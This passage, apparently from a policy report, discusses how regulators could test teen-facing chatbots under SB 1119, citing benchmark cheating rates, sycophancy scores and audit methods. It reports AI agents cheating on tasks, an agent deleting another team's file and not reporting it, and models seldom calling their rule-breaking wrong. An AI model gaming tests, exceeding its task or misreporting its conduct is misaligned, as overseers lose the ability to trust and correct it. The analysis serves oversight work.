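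The remaining safeguard is to monitor real use. An operator could grade a random sample of teenagers' conversations each month and compare the results with those of its test. If violations appeared in 1 percent of test conversations but 5 percent of the monthly sample, the test would no longer represent what teenagers do with the chatbot. The monthly sample would also help the operator detect unannounced updates and new uses of an unchanged product.

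Under SB 1119, operators that admit children must give third parties a public way to report child safety incidents, and California's attorney general must set up a complaint system by January 1, 2028. Such reports can support monitoring by revealing problems that no tester had imagined, but they can't measure how common a behavior is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, of which an AI classifier labeled 328 as sycophancy. Nobody has verified the incidents, and people who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it.

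### What testers measure now

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a tracker in December 2026 that publishes results from 17 benchmarks for models from many developers. The tracker is therefore one of the closest existing equivalents to an independent conformance test. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage, deleted a file another team was using, and didn't report it.

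The table shows some of the 20 models' results, which come from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, and the testers repeated each variant five times. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore come mostly from one scenario, so it is weak evidence about tasks outside the test. The gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to come mostly from one scenario.

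The results also show why a test of one version can't stand in for a test of another. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon came out six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. A more capable model isn't necessarily better behaved. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and according to CyberScoop, the tendency to cheat was unrelated to a model's capability. When users challenged the models about breaking the rules, the models described this as wrong less than half the time, so asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for observing it.

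Gray Swan also has a sycophancy benchmark, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 percent. A state could use a similar arrangement to test whether chatbots flatter teenagers, though it would need scenarios involving children and a definition of sycophancy that matched its law.

Automated behavioral audits cover more kinds of conduct. An auditing model plays the user in simulated conversations and another model grades the replies, as in Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, applied the method to ten models with 809 measures of helpful or harmful behavior. Experts reviewed a sample, and their majority view matched the AI grader's in 83.3 percent of cases. The models' rankings changed with the user's age and the weight given to each measure, so a good overall rank doesn't show that a chatbot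 is suitable for teenagers.

ImpactBench's breadth also limits what it can show about any single rule. Its 48,540 conversations average six per measure for each model. A model that behaved well in all six could still misbehave up to 39 percent of the time. Audits like this can help a regulator find problems worth testing properly, but they don't include the thousands of conversations needed to compare two versions on one rule.

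Government guidance has concentrated on other kinds of tests. In January 2026, NIST published draft practices for automated benchmarks. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes them as preliminary and voluntary. A later guide from NAAIMES builds on these practices and recommends using the same graders and scoring rules for every version. But it deals mostly with what models can do, and it explicitly leaves out "propensity evaluations", such as tests for flattery, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

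In August 2026, NIST proposed a four-stage method to help organizations design their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Custom tests suit products as different as a homework helper and an AI companion better than a single test does. But they make it hard for a regulator to compare two operators unless their tests include some of the same conversations.

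A legislature that wanted to cite an accepted technical standard for testing sycophancy would have trouble finding one. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline meant to give standards bodies a starting point, puts specific testing methods in an appendix because they are so diverse and some are not yet mature.

### Who could run the tests

No single organization has everything it needs to test a chatbot well.

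| Tester | Best access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The finished product and its users' conversations | Benefits from choosing easy tests |
| Developer | Weights, old versions and the model's internal activity | May not see the operator's instructions and filters |
| Auditor under SB 1119 | The operator's documents | Has no express right to run its own tests |
| University or private lab | The API and ordinary accounts | Can't see real conversations |
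| Government institute | Whatever the law or the company allows | May lack the authority to test products |

The operator should test every version because it can do so before release and fix any problems it finds, but someone else has to check the results. SB 1119 gives auditors access to all documentation "reasonably necessary" for their work, but operators can restrict copying and require auditors to read it on the premises. An auditor could therefore confirm that a test took place but be unable to repeat it.

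University researchers can repeat a test only slowly if they have to copy the replies by hand. A sample of 4,750 conversations with 20 turns each has 95,000 replies, far too many for research assistants to copy. Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer automated access that reproduces the consumer product as closely as possible. For behavioral requirements, this access should include accounts set to different ages, with memory and filters switched on. The tester would still need to run some conversations by hand in the real app to check that the automated version behaves the same way.

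NIST has the technical expertise but is an unlikely enforcer. It says in its evaluation FAQ that it does not conduct product testing, choose which systems to test, or test technology that its owner hasn't submitted. An operator with a bad chatbot could therefore avoid testing by not submitting it.

A state attorney general can open a chatbot account without the company's cooperation. States already send underage buyers into shops to check whether the shops will sell them tobacco, and an adult investigator using a child's account could test a chatbot in a similar way. Investigators could find individual violations this way and save the conversations as evidence. But to measure how often violations happen, or to compare a new version with one the company has retired, they would need the company's records or conversations that somebody saved before the old version disappeared.
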